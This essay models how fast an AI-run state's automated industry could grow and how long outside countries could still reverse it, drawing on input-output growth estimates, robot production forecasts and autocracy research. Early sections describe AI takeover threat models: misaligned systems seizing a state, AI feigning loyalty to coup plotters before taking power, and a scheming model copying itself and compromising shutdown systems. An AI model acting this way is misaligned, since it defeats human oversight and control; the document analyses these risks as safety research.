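# How long other countries could still reverse an AI-run state as its automated economy grows

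## The question and the terms it needs

The question is how long other countries could still overpower a state that has an automated economy and whose police, army and ministries run on AI. An automated economy is one in which AI and robots do all the work needed to produce more factories, energy, chips and robots. An autocrat may rule the state, or the AI systems may have escaped the autocrat's control and gained lasting hold of the state, with goals their makers did not intend, which is called a misaligned AI takeover. In both cases the inhabitants have lost most of the ways in which populations and elites used to remove their rulers, so foreign powers are the remaining check. That check probably weakens with time, because an economy that can manufacture its own workers may grow far faster than one that has to wait for people to grow up and learn a trade. A state that outsiders could overpower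 this year may therefore be too strong for them a few years later.

No AI-run state with an automated economy exists yet. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) reported that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code, but that hardly any autonomous robots were at work and nobody had built the factories an automated economy would need. Growth models of such an economy, including Binder's, therefore describe what would happen if automation were complete.

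### Why the state's own people could not remove its rulers

Even a dictator depends on soldiers to supply force, officials to carry out decisions, and a large workforce to produce goods. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) argued that this dependence spreads power through societies, including dictatorships.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* traces how autocrats lost office between 1948 and 2012. In the 1960s and 70s, almost half of those who lost office were removed by a military coup. In the last decade of the data that share was under 10%, while the share who fell amid a revolt had tripled since the end of the Cold War, from 4% to 12%. Both coups and revolts depend on how the security forces respond. A coup needs only a handful of plotters, but the rest of the army has to go along or stand aside. A revolt needs tens of thousands of people in the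 streets, and its chances then depend heavily on whether the security forces defect. Some scholars credit the relatively professional armies of Egypt and Tunisia with resisting calls for a crackdown in 2011. Syria's security services, which were largely clan-based and very loyal, rallied to the regime.

If AI systems can do the strikers' jobs, a strike does the ruler little harm. If drones and robots do the policing, nobody in the ranks can refuse to fire. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) described an automated force built to follow a dictator's orders with total loyalty and put down uprisings. Rulers funded by oil can already ignore their taxpayers, and Binder thinks full automation could turn every state into a petrostate. Tom Davidson, one of the researchers behind the Forethought report, discussed Ghana's history of coups in the podcast interview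 *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025). He said that whoever held power needed the rest of society to cooperate for the country to function well. Sufficiently powerful AI might provide a substitute for that cooperation.

How far this goes depends on how completely AI replaces people. A ruler who still needs human technicians for one task in twenty has to keep them content, and they may have more leverage than ever because they are few and hard to replace. AI systems also won't necessarily obey the ruler blindly. Forethought expects real pressure to build systems that follow the law and not just the leader, and an army of machines that refused illegal orders would also limit the ruler's power. This report considers the case where that effort has failed.

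Coups are a partial exception. Someone who planted a secret loyalty in the army's AI, or hacked it, could take the state from the autocrat without persuading any soldiers. But such a coup would change who gives the orders and leave everyone else as powerless as before. Forethought also warns that if the plotters rely on AI systems that only pretend to share their aims, the coup may succeed at first, but those systems may then seize power themselves.

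### What counts as reversal

Reversal is outside action that wholly or partly removes the rulers or AI systems in charge, or their means of staying in power.

The mildest form of reversal is slowing the build-out. Outsiders might withhold chips and machine tools or wreck power plants, so that the automated industry grows more slowly or shrinks for a while. The rulers stay in power, but outsiders gain time, which helps only if they use it.

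Disabling the AI systems would go much further, because an autocrat would lose workforce, army and administration at once. The people who used to do those jobs may have scattered, and others may never have learned them. But the population could depend on the same systems for water and food, in which case whoever switches them off would need a plan for running the country immediately afterwards.

Outsiders could instead try to replace the rulers, but the record of ordinary dictatorships is discouraging. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. It defines a regime by the rules, written or not, that determine who can belong to the leading group and whether that group can restrain the leader. By this definition, only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter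 led to democracy. After assassins killed Anwar Sadat, for example, Hosni Mubarak took over from within the inner circle and Egypt's regime survived. The paper's preliminary evidence also suggests that democracy is less likely to follow when the dictator had wide personal discretion, when the regime was forced from power, and when its end was violent. All three conditions would probably hold if a foreign army overthrew an automated autocracy.

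It is a stretch to apply these odds to a state without human soldiers or officials, but most of the differences make reversal less likely. A successor would inherit a state apparatus that obeys whoever holds the controls, and so would a foreign occupier. Even the ruler's death may change little because, as Forethought suggests, a ruler could leave behind AI systems instructed to pursue the same goals far into the future.

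After a misaligned AI takeover, disabling the AI systems and replacing the rulers are the same task. There is no human leader to arrest or bribe into exile. The systems may also be spread across many places. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that by the time humans discover a scheming model, it could have copied itself many times and compromised the systems meant to shut it down. Disabling most of the copies might therefore accomplish little.

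### Steady growth and growth that speeds up

The doubling time is the time output takes to double. At a continuous growth rate of *g* per year, it is 0.69/*g* years (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). National economies have lately doubled about every 30 years, a growth rate of 2.3% a year. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy would double in roughly one year, a growth rate of 69%.

Growth at a constant rate is exponential, so every doubling takes the same amount of time. An economy that starts at size 1 with a doubling time of four years reaches size 2 in year 4, size 4 in year 8, size 8 in year 12 and size 16 in year 16.

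In superexponential growth, the growth rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling again takes four years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the economy reaches 2 times its starting size after 4 years, 4 times after 6, 8 times after 7 and 16 times after 7.5.

Why might an automated economy behave like the second series? Twice as many factories, staffed by twice as many robots, produce twice as much. If the doubled population of AIs also finds any improvement in how things are made, output more than doubles, and the next round goes faster. That is MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument. Binder's calculation holds technology fixed and so yields a steady rate. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson used a simple equation for the accelerating case:

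Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is output at the start and k sets the pace of growth. With Y₀ = 1 and k = 1/8, the equation gives exactly the second series above. It also gives infinite output at year 8, so any real economy has to hit some physical limit and leave the curve before then. Davidson adds that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much.

The two series look alike to outsiders early on. In year 4 both economies have doubled once. An analyst who assumed steady growth would expect the next three doublings to take twelve years, but on the accelerating path they take three and a half. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote a prediction by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that world output will complete a doubling in four years before it first doubles in one year. The four-year doubling would give a warning that anyone could see in the statistics. But one mid-sized state could go through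 several fast doublings before they showed up in the global total.

Acceleration also changes the effect of a head start, meaning the time by which one state begins automated growth before its rivals. With a one-year doubling time, a two-year lead means four times the production, as Binder notes, and the ratio stays at four once the rival is growing at the same rate. When growth accelerates, the ratio can keep rising even though both economies follow the same growth curve. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy example in which output is e raised to the square of elapsed time and the leader starts one unit of time earlier. The leader's economy is about 20 times the follower's when the follower has been growing for one unit, and about 150 times when it has been growing for two.

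Accelerating growth also changes how much time outsiders can gain by slowing the build-out. Suppose they destroy half of the state's industry. If that industry doubles every year at a steady rate, the strike sets it back one year, whenever it happens. On the accelerating path above, a strike in year 4 returns the economy to its starting size, a delay of four years. Destroying half in the middle of year 8 delays it by only six months, or less if the state keeps the better production methods it has learned in the meantime.

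### The intervention window

The intervention window is the period in which outsiders have reason to act and could still achieve reversal at a cost they would accept. Four dates fix it:

1. Automated growth begins.
2. Outsiders recognise the danger.
3. Outsiders are ready to act, with the forces, the allies and the political decision in place.
4. Action can no longer succeed at a price they would pay.

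The usable time runs from the third date to the fourth. Recognition alone does not stop the state's growth, so if a government spends two years convincing its allies, the state grows for those two years.

The dates need not arrive in this order. An open coup might alarm neighbouring countries well before any automated factory opens, while AI systems that rule from behind a human figurehead could delay recognition by years. If readiness comes after the fourth date, there is no usable time. If the state already has a secure nuclear arsenal, the fourth date may have passed before growth starts, at least for an invasion.

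The fourth date is different from the point at which a state gains a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. A state can close the window long before that point, because defeating an intervention, or making the likely losses unacceptable to other countries, takes much less than conquering the world.

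Writers on explosive growth have mostly not addressed how long other countries could still reverse an AI-run state. Davidson's essay is about whether one country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, and it explicitly sets aside whether others would use force to stop it. In the LessWrong discussion of *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter argued that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else with a head start of years, or perhaps months, as long as the others neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong blockade. The commenter doubted that a blockade would necessarily work.

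The usable time is what remains after outsiders have recognised the danger and prepared, so modest changes in growth or warning can change it a lot. In an invented example, the fourth date falls when the state's industry has reached eight times its starting size, which takes three doublings. The outsiders' own industry stands still, and they need a year to recognise the danger and another eighteen months to prepare. If the state's industry doubles every year, the fourth date comes after three years and the outsiders have six months to act. At half that growth rate, with a doubling every two years, the fourth date comes after six years and they have three and a half years to act, seven times as long. Recognising the danger six months sooner would double the usable time in the fast case and lengthen it by a seventh in the slow one.

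## How fast automated industry could double

In the example at the end of the last section, shortening the doubling time from two years to one cut outsiders' usable time to a seventh. An industry that needs no people can grow only as fast as its machines can make more machines. Researchers can roughly estimate its doubling time from national statistics on what it takes to make a machine, a power plant or a tonne of steel.

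### Why labour limits growth today

A country gains little from adding machines without workers to run them, just as a workshop with one machinist gains little from a second lathe. Binder points out that people in the US consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Investing more would not help much, because nobody would be free to staff the extra factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that machines have always needed people alongside them, so a country that keeps adding machines eventually runs short of workers.

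Robots remove the limit that the supply of workers puts on growth, because factories can build more of them. A steel mill can supply a robot factory, whose robots then build and run a second steel mill. Output that would have been useless without workers can then be used to expand further, so growth compounds.

Binder measures this growth in physical output rather than GDP. If machines make everything, including more machines, prices fall so far that dollar totals mean little. Worried neighbours would also want to know the physical output, since it determines how many drones and missiles the state can build.

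### The maximum growth rate, step by step

Imagine an economy with a single good, a machine that can build copies of itself. A stock of 100 machines turns out new ones at a rate of 90 a year, after subtracting what it uses up as parts and materials, and 10 a year wear out. If nobody consumes anything, the stock grows at a rate of 0.8 a year and doubles in 0.69/0.8 = 0.87 years, a little over ten months. (After a full year there are about 220 machines and not 180, because the new ones start building straight away.)

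In general, the growth rate *g* of a one-good economy is

g = (1 − a)/b − d

where *a* is the share of output that production itself uses up, *b* is the capital needed for each unit of yearly output, and *d* is the share of capital that wears out each year. With *a* = 0.55, *b* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.1, the formula gives the 0.8 of the example. Halving the capital requirement would raise the rate to 1.7, while abolishing wear altogether would raise it only to 0.9. How much equipment production ties up matters far more here than how long the equipment lasts.

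Industries depend on one another, so slow ones hold back fast ones. In a hypothetical economy of machines and power stations where nothing wears out, suppose one machine can build either two more machines or two power stations a year. One power station generates enough electricity in a year to build either half a power station or two machines. With unlimited electricity, the machines could double every four months. The power stations would take about seventeen months to double even if all their electricity went into building more of them. Since some of it must go into building machines, the two together can grow at a continuous rate of at most 46% a year, doubling about every eighteen months.

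In this economy, doubling the speed at which machines build raises the growth rate only from 0.46 to 0.48, while doubling the output of power stations raises it to 0.85. A ruler could spend heavily on better robots and gain almost no extra growth until the power supply improved.

The same logic applies to hundreds of industries, using input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. These tables record what each industry buys from every other, such as how much electricity and ore goes into a dollar's worth of aluminium. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the US would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. That result supports the method, but the US economy changed far less between 1945 and 1950 than today's economy would change by becoming automated.

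The fastest steady growth of such an economy satisfies

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

*x* lists the yearly output of every industry. *Ax* is the materials and energy that industries use up, *Dx* replaces worn-out equipment and buildings, and *gBx* is the new capital that lets every industry expand at the rate *g*. Nothing goes to households or abroad. One mix of industries gives the largest possible *g*. This maximum growth rate is also called the von Neumann rate, after John von Neumann, who published the underlying model in 1937.

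QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* explains that von Neumann's own version divides time into periods, and each period's inputs can't exceed what the previous period produced. The problem is to find the largest factor by which the output of every good can grow each period. Von Neumann also proved that the economy has an equilibrium in which the growth factor equals the interest factor. In the one-machine economy above, someone who borrowed 100 machines would therefore owe about 220 a year later. At such interest rates, anything that pays off slowly is a bad investment, which affects how an automated economy would design its factories.

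### American industry without workers

Binder applied this method to the US in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 essay series. The calculation uses 2017 data on 398 industries. It adds figures for the amount of equipment and buildings in each industry and how fast they wear out, plus about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power plants that private industry relies on. Technology stays as it was in 2017, except that robots and AI do all the work.

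In the central case, a robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time employees because it works almost around the clock. Humanoid robots have mostly cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but manufacturers have built few of them, and they use much the same parts as cars. Binder reports that the Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized one for around $13,500.

The robots' brains run in data centres, and nobody knows how much computing they would need. Binder relies on a 2020 estimate by Carlsmith that a million billion calculations per second would plausibly match a human brain. On that figure, a server with eight AI chips, which costs $425,000 including its share of the building and power supply, can do the thinking of about 130 workers. But the top of Carlsmith's plausible range is ten thousand times the bottom.

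The growth rate also depends on how many hours a week the equipment runs. The table gives Binder's annual growth rates, with doubling times in brackets.

| Use of equipment | Robots and computing free | Central costs | Tenfold costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| Full capacity within existing shifts | 0.77 (0.90 years) | 0.72 (0.97 years) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
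| Round the clock, with stops for maintenance | 0.85 (0.82 years) | 0.79 (0.88 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
| Every hour of the week, no stops | 1.38 (0.50 years) | 1.26 (0.55 years) | 0.69 (1.0 year) |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two rows. Robots could service machines faster than human crews do, but furnaces would still have to cool and cutting tools would still go blunt.

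The pace depends mainly on ordinary heavy industry. Even if robots and computing cost nothing, the round-the-clock rate would rise only from 0.79 to 0.85. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, construction makes up 19.5% of output, compared with 4.7% today, and machinery 17.1%, compared with 1.1%. Robot manufacturing accounts for just 1.4%. The US economy would need years to reach this mix, and the rates describe industry after it has done so. They also leave out construction delays and consumption, which later sections cover.

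If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the round-the-clock growth rate in the table falls by about two-fifths, and each doubling takes seven months longer. This conflicts with a later article in which Binder wrote that such a cost increase would make no significant difference to growth. The slowdown hardly matters for whether an industrial explosion is possible at all, but three doublings would take four and a half years instead of just over two and a half, and the extra time could determine whether outsiders are able to act.

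The AI-run state might not be the US, so Binder repeated the calculation for 18 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. This version assumes free labour and divides each economy into only 45 industries. Germany grows slowest, at 0.39 a year, which means doubling every 1.8 years. France grows at 0.68 and doubles every year. The average is 0.54, or doubling every 1.3 years, excluding Ireland, where multinationals' accounting inflates output, and the UK, whose capital data look faulty. The coarser data probably make all the rates somewhat too low, since the US rate is 0.54 here and 0.61 in the detailed version.

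None of those 18 countries is an autocracy. Binder could not find reliable data for China, but expects its rate to be somewhat higher because Chinese production uses more labour and less machinery.

### Factories designed for cheap labour

All these figures are based on the production methods of 2017, when American firms paid people high wages and bought expensive machinery to avoid hiring more of them. Binder expects considerably faster growth once methods can change. He reran the calculation with four changes, using methods that exist now or existed in the past. His starting rate was 0.68 a year, which is close to the round-the-clock figure above but allows for short construction delays.

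The best-supported change, and the one Binder trusts most, is to stop paying for things that only human workers need. Companies that employ nobody need no offices, canteens or payroll departments, and their trucks need no cabs. Cutting all this raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 per year, a doubling time of about nine and a half months. The largest savings come from office and commercial buildings. The estimate involves some guesswork, such as how much legal and accounting work an automated firm would still buy, but the change doesn't require redesigning industrial equipment such as blast furnaces.

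Cheaper equipment that wears out sooner could help nearly as much, though the evidence for this is weaker. An economy that doubles every year grows a billionfold over the life of a thirty-year machine, so for almost all of that life the machine is a negligible part of the economy. Building a flimsier machine now and replacing it later would be better. Under the more ambitious assumptions about how far designers could take this, the change alone adds just under 0.17 to the rate of 0.68, about half of it from lighter buildings. Those assumptions are engineering estimates by the AI model Claude and are not based on measurements. Binder thinks a uniform 10% saving on capital is probably conservative.

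Better management adds less. In a typical manufacturing industry, the top tenth of plants produce at least 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs, and AI could presumably run every plant well. But only about a third of the productivity gap between good and bad plants comes from things AI could fix, such as management practices and research. Some of what good plants save is also labour, which automation would make cheap anyway. Binder had to guess how much of the saving is labour, and assumed half.

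The last change is to use more robots and fewer specialised machines. Robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of today's wage, so many industries would do better with many robots and simple tools than with one expensive production line. In Binder's model, half of all industries cut their other capital per unit of output by more than half. But economists' estimates of how readily firms swap labour for machinery are based on small changes in wages, and nobody knows whether those estimates hold when the price of labour falls by more than 90%. Binder advises against taking these results too seriously.

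With all four changes, the growth rate is 1.28 a year, or 1.41 under the ambitious assumptions about flimsier equipment. Industry then doubles about every six months.

Old statistics can help check the labour-for-machinery swap, because American firms once used more labour. In the US tables, the maximum growth rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947, when the tables begin. Over those decades manufacturers replaced workers with machinery, which made each worker more productive but tied up more capital in every tonne of output. If robots are cheap, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and modest equipment may be a better model for automated industry than a 2017 mill with five workers and far more machinery.

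Binder therefore used a computer program to choose the cheapest recipe for each good from five years between 1947 and 2017. Only 97 of the 398 industries make goods similar enough across the decades to compare. When the choice is limited to the most reliable comparisons, those in tonnes or kilowatt-hours, and the costs of human presence are removed, the growth rate is 1.12 a year, so output doubles in about seven and a half months. With all 97 industries, better management and flimsier equipment, the rate reaches 1.69 to 1.84, and output doubles in four and a half to five months.

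Binder's overall estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. The slow end has much better support than the fast end. A doubling time of seven or eight months assumes that robots don't need offices and that old ways of making basic materials would work again. A doubling time below five months requires several shakier assumptions to hold at once. Binder has not recalculated how quickly an economy using these methods would run down its resources.

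### Robot payback and other estimates

MacAskill and Moorhouse make a much shorter calculation, based on how quickly a robot earns back its price. Their example is a robot that costs $100,000 and takes over a job that pays $50,000 a year. They estimate that it can work about five times as many hours as a person, so its work is worth $250,000 a year. After $25,000 a year for electricity, maintenance and other running costs, the robot pays for itself in less than six months. If its owner spends all the income on more robots, the number of robots doubles about every six months. They think the number could grow even faster at first, because outside investors would rush to invest.

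But this payback calculation values the robot's work at today's wages. That is reasonable for the first robots, which replace paid workers one at a time, but the price of such work would fall as robots multiplied. The calculation also assumes the price of a robot stays the same, although a robot industry a hundred times the size would need new steelworks and power stations. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot doing $260,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in six weeks, but that the whole economy would take more than ten months to double, even with its equipment running round the clock.

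Payback times mostly describe the early stage of growth, when existing industry can supply the parts and robots are still a tiny share of the economy. During this stage, other countries might see the number of robots double several times before total industrial output doubles once.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also give an example in which an automated factory takes two years to build another like it, and three-quarters of all factories do this while the rest make other goods. The number of factories then grows by a factor of 1.75 every two years and doubles about every two and a half years. This is slower than Binder's results, partly because each factory takes two years to build and a quarter of capacity goes to other uses. An autocrat who wanted weapons or palaces would also divert some capacity.

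Other researchers have also estimated that automated industry could double in about a year. Binder lists a 2025 estimate by Davidson and Hadshar as consistent with his own, along with work by Hanson, by Trammell and Korinek, and by the research group Epoch AI. The agreement suggests that the result doesn't depend on one set of tables. But every one of these estimates assumes that robots can do all the work, so the agreement is not evidence that they ever will be able to.

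### What full automation assumes

Vasco Grilo reposted an interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* by Moorhouse (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum and objected that Binder's analyses showed an industrial explosion to be possible but did very little to show how likely it was. Binder concedes much of this. He argues that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect forecasting that full automation won't happen, but grants that they may be right.

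The case that industry will be automated has to come from robotics. MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots in 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person, but noted that surgical robots under human control can peel a quail's egg without breaking the membrane. This suggests that robots lack skill more than they lack good hardware. Binder similarly argues that machines can do delicate work if something competent controls them, because people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. By 2026 AI systems could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, which is still a long way from running a steelworks without people.

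Progress could also stall partway, a case Jones and Tonetti modelled in a January 2026 paper that draws on some 70 years of US data. In their model, tasks complement each other, so the ones that machines still do badly hold back the whole economy. Growth eventually explodes, but it accelerates so slowly that output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. Their result differs from Binder's largely because Binder's economy starts growing after machines have taken over the last task, whereas theirs takes decades to automate every task.

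A few tasks that still need people may not slow growth much, however. If people still have to do one task in twenty, Binder reckons, production can grow twentyfold before it runs out of workers, because everyone whose job has disappeared can move to the jobs that are left. Twentyfold growth is more than four doublings, and three were enough to close the intervention window in the earlier example. But this works only if people can learn the remaining jobs. If laid-off accountants can't learn to maintain the machines in a chip factory, for example, that one small industry could hold back all the others, as the power stations did in the two-good economy.

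Binder's method also treats a country as a closed economy that makes everything it needs. This is roughly true of the US, which has nearly every industry in the tables. A smaller state might have robots and AI but no makers of machine tools or advanced chips. It could not reach these growth rates until it had built those industries, and until then it would depend on foreign suppliers, who could refuse to sell.

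## The slow first years of an automated build-out

The growth rates in the previous section apply to an economy that already makes mostly machinery, metals and buildings, but today's economies mostly serve consumers. When robots first become able to do all physical work, hardly any of them will exist, and there will be too few machine tools, smelters and power plants to make them in large numbers.

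Binder expects investors to bid against each other for machinery and construction workers, prices of physical goods to rise, and idle factories to start up again. For a while, more people might work in factories than before. An AI-run state could allocate machine tools by decree instead of through bidding, but it would still be limited to the tools already made.

### A small automated sector in an ordinary economy

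Binder begins with a simplified model. Someone sets up a group of fully automated factories inside an otherwise ordinary economy. The group reinvests everything it produces, and every year it also receives a fixed share of the old economy's output. Its capital *K* then grows according to

dK/dt = gK + sY

where *g* is the maximum growth rate, *Y* is the old economy's yearly output, which stays constant, and *s* is the share it hands over. At first nearly all the growth comes from *sY*, because the automated sector owns almost nothing. Later *gK* is far larger. If a unit of yearly output takes *b* units of capital, the automated sector matches the old economy, and total output has doubled, after

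T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gb/s)

years.

Americans put about 13% of GDP into buildings, equipment and housing. That is roughly the most an automated sector could receive at the start, because factories have little use for anything else the economy makes. With *s* at 13%, *g* at 0.6 and *b* at 3, the first doubling takes 4.5 years. Cutting *s* by a factor of 130, to 0.1%, raises that to 12.5 years, which is less than three times as long.

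The share matters so little because halving it sets the automated sector back only about one doubling, or a little over a year at this growth rate. A lower growth rate lengthens every doubling. If *g* falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the first doubling takes 6.9 years with the large share and almost 23 with the small one. Outsiders would therefore gain about a year by persuading investors to withhold half their money, and much more by making the factories reproduce more slowly.

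### From consumer goods to power plants

Binder's fuller model divides the US economy into 71 industries. An imaginary planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to add more. No industry can produce more than its equipment allows. Consumption and foreign trade stay as they are today, so all extra output goes back into domestic industry.

A planner's final goal makes little difference to what it should build first. According to the turnpike theorem, a planner with a long enough horizon should first move to the fastest-growing mix of industries and switch to the desired product only near the end, like a driver who goes out of the way to reach a motorway. A ruler who wanted as many missiles as possible in ten years would spend most of the decade building steelworks and power stations. So if such a state built few weapons in its early years, other countries could conclude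 very little about its intentions.

Machinery and metals double within months, because the US makes so little of them today. Electricity and other utilities take longest, because they are already a large part of the economy, which leaves less slack to redirect, and because power plants need a lot of capital. Everything else needs energy, so Binder uses utility output as the best single measure of the economy's size. The table shows how long utility output takes to grow, counting the cost of robots and computing.

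| Energy output compared with the start | Equipment used as today | Equipment used round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

If the economy had started with the fastest-growing mix of industries, three doublings would have taken 3.9 years with equipment used as it is today and 2.9 years with equipment running round the clock. The slow start therefore gives outsiders almost four extra years in the first case and two in the second. They get this extra time only once, because by the third doubling the economy is growing at close to its maximum rate.

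Tearing down existing buildings and equipment for parts would probably save the state little time. The US has about $50 trillion worth of them, much of it in shops, offices and houses that an automated economy wouldn't build. When Binder let the planner scrap these and reuse the parts, this saved a few months at most, even with an unrealistically high share of the parts recovered. People are using most of this capital, and houses contain few parts suitable for a smelter.

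That calculation assumes that living standards are maintained, but a ruler who no longer needs the population might let them fall. The quickest gain would probably come from cutting off household electricity. American households use more than a third of the country's electricity, so this would give industry at least 50% more without any new power stations. AI systems that had taken over the state might have even less reason than a human ruler to keep supplying households.

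### Building time and saving

The figures above assume that a new factory starts work as soon as the state has paid for it, but construction takes months or years. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière 2026, for Epoch AI) estimates that six to nine months would be realistic in China if money were no object, while similar projects elsewhere usually take two years or more. American firms can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months.

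Binder assumes that automated crews working day and night would need about half a year for buildings and five weeks for equipment, an average delay of 0.3 to 0.5 years. This delay raises the first doubling time of energy output from 2.4 years to about four. The estimate is optimistic by the standards of today's construction, since large power stations and mines usually take longer to build than car factories, and energy is already the slowest industry to grow.

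Saving matters too, because output that people consume can't go into new factories. The next table combines both effects, with equipment running round the clock. Each cell gives the time to the first doubling of energy output, then the extra time to the second.

| Share of output saved | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as industry can use | 2.4 years, then 1.4 | 4.1 years, then 1.9 | 5.6 years, then 2.2 |
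| 50% | 2.6 years, then 1.9 | 4.3 years, then 2.3 | 5.8 years, then 2.6 |
| 30% | 3.8 years, then 2.8 | 5.3 years, then 3.2 | 6.7 years, then over 3.3 |

Saving more than about 70% of output brings no further gain, because the industries that make machines and buildings can't expand any faster. Raising the saving rate from 50% to the maximum brings the first doubling forward by only about two months, while cutting the construction delay from a year to six months brings it forward by about a year and a half.

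The early years could be slower than in Binder's model, which leaves out the time investors would need to react and the fact that the first automated building crews would still be learning. The model also leaves out that the economy will probably have shifted towards automation and machine-building before robots can do everything, which would shorten the transition.

### How quickly the robots could arrive

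In Binder's model, if equipment runs round the clock, there are more than 20 million robots by about year four and hundreds of millions by year eight. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. If every suitable reducer in the world went into humanoids, manufacturers could build about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production of 1.5 to 3 million a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck.

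Reaching Binder's 20 million robots by year four would require something like the plausible path, with production still climbing steeply in the fourth year. On the clearly achievable path, the robots would arrive later. But Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories, and they leave out robots that build other robots, which would speed up production after the first few waves. Their figures also cover the whole world, and a single state might have to import its reducers.

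Factory space is a smaller problem. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take 40,000 people and running them 40,000 to 120,000, which a mid-sized country could supply.

### People directed by AI

Until there are enough robots, people will have to do most of the physical work, and AI could make them much more productive. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes workers who carry phones or other sensors so that an AI can watch them work and advise them in real time. The AI could also reorganise whole factories and coordinate thousands of people on one project. This stage needs no advances in robotics, so it could begin first.

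They estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold, by multiplying three gains:

- **Better workers, about 2 times.** Within a firm, the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- **Better-run firms, about 3 times.** Top firms are roughly three times as productive as the average.
- **More manual workers, about 2 times.** People who lose office jobs to AI could move into physical work.

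The product is 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to 10. That is probably too high for the first few years. The first two gains overlap, since a well-run firm is partly one that gets more out of its workers. Doubling the number of workers also won't double the output of a blast furnace already running at capacity. Davidson and Hadshar call their paper a rough research note. When they estimate how fast robots could multiply, they allow for a gain of only two to four times from better control of machines, because new factories are hard to build quickly.

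Even a doubling or tripling would matter to outsiders, because the state could begin its build-out before it had many robots. But during this stage the ruler would still depend on millions of manual workers, who, like foreign powers, could act as a check on the ruler, in their case by striking or working slowly. The sensors that guide these workers would also make it easier to catch those who did.

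### Would an autocracy build faster?

In a January 2026 Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discussed why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. Such a regime might become the dominant industrial power even if another country built human-level AI first. In a later Forethought interview, the economist Phil Trammell discussed whether autocracies could outgrow democracies.

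Using 200 years of data on railway freight, energy use, iron and steel, and manufacturing, Gerring, Gjerløw and Knutsen conclude in *Regimes and Industrialization* (2020) that industrialisation is one of the few areas where autocracies may do significantly better than democracies. They argue that autocrats favour heavy industry because it rewards the narrow elites they depend on and equips their armies. Autocrats can also seize land and crush local opposition, while an elected government may spend years in court. Earlier research also found that autocracies save more on average, though that result is less robust.

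Binder's figures give a rough idea of how large this advantage could be. Suppose a democracy saves 30% of its output and takes a year to bring new capital into use, while an autocracy saves as much as its industry can absorb and takes six months. If both start with the same economy on the same day, the autocracy doubles its energy output after 4.1 years and the democracy after 6.7. The autocracy reaches its second doubling more than four years before the democracy does.

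But a frightened democracy might not stay that slow. In Moorhouse's interview, Binder argued that competition makes it hard for any country to settle for low growth. Democracies have also mobilised quickly in wartime. According to Denain and Rivière, American tank production in the Second World War reached a growth rate of about 4.5-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for Soviet tanks, although the Soviet Union was fighting on its own territory.

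### The Soviet record

Between 1928 and 1940, the Soviet Union tried to industrialise by force. Western economists who later reconstructed its accounts estimated that investment rose from about an eighth of national output in 1928 to about a quarter in 1937, while household consumption fell from around four-fifths to little more than half. The state forced peasants into collective farms and kept exporting grain to pay for foreign machinery during a famine that killed millions.

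Heavy industry grew very fast. Steel production rose from about 4 million tonnes in 1928 to 18 million in 1940, and electricity generation increased almost tenfold, doubling every three to four years. But the economy as a whole grew by only 5 or 6% a year, doubling in twelve to fourteen years. Forced saving changed what the country produced much more than it changed the overall growth rate.

Part of the reason is that Soviet factories needed workers. The state could move peasants into industry only once, and as Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel note in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, extra hammers are worth less without workers to use them. Full automation would remove that limit, so forced saving could raise output far more in an automated state than it did under Stalin.

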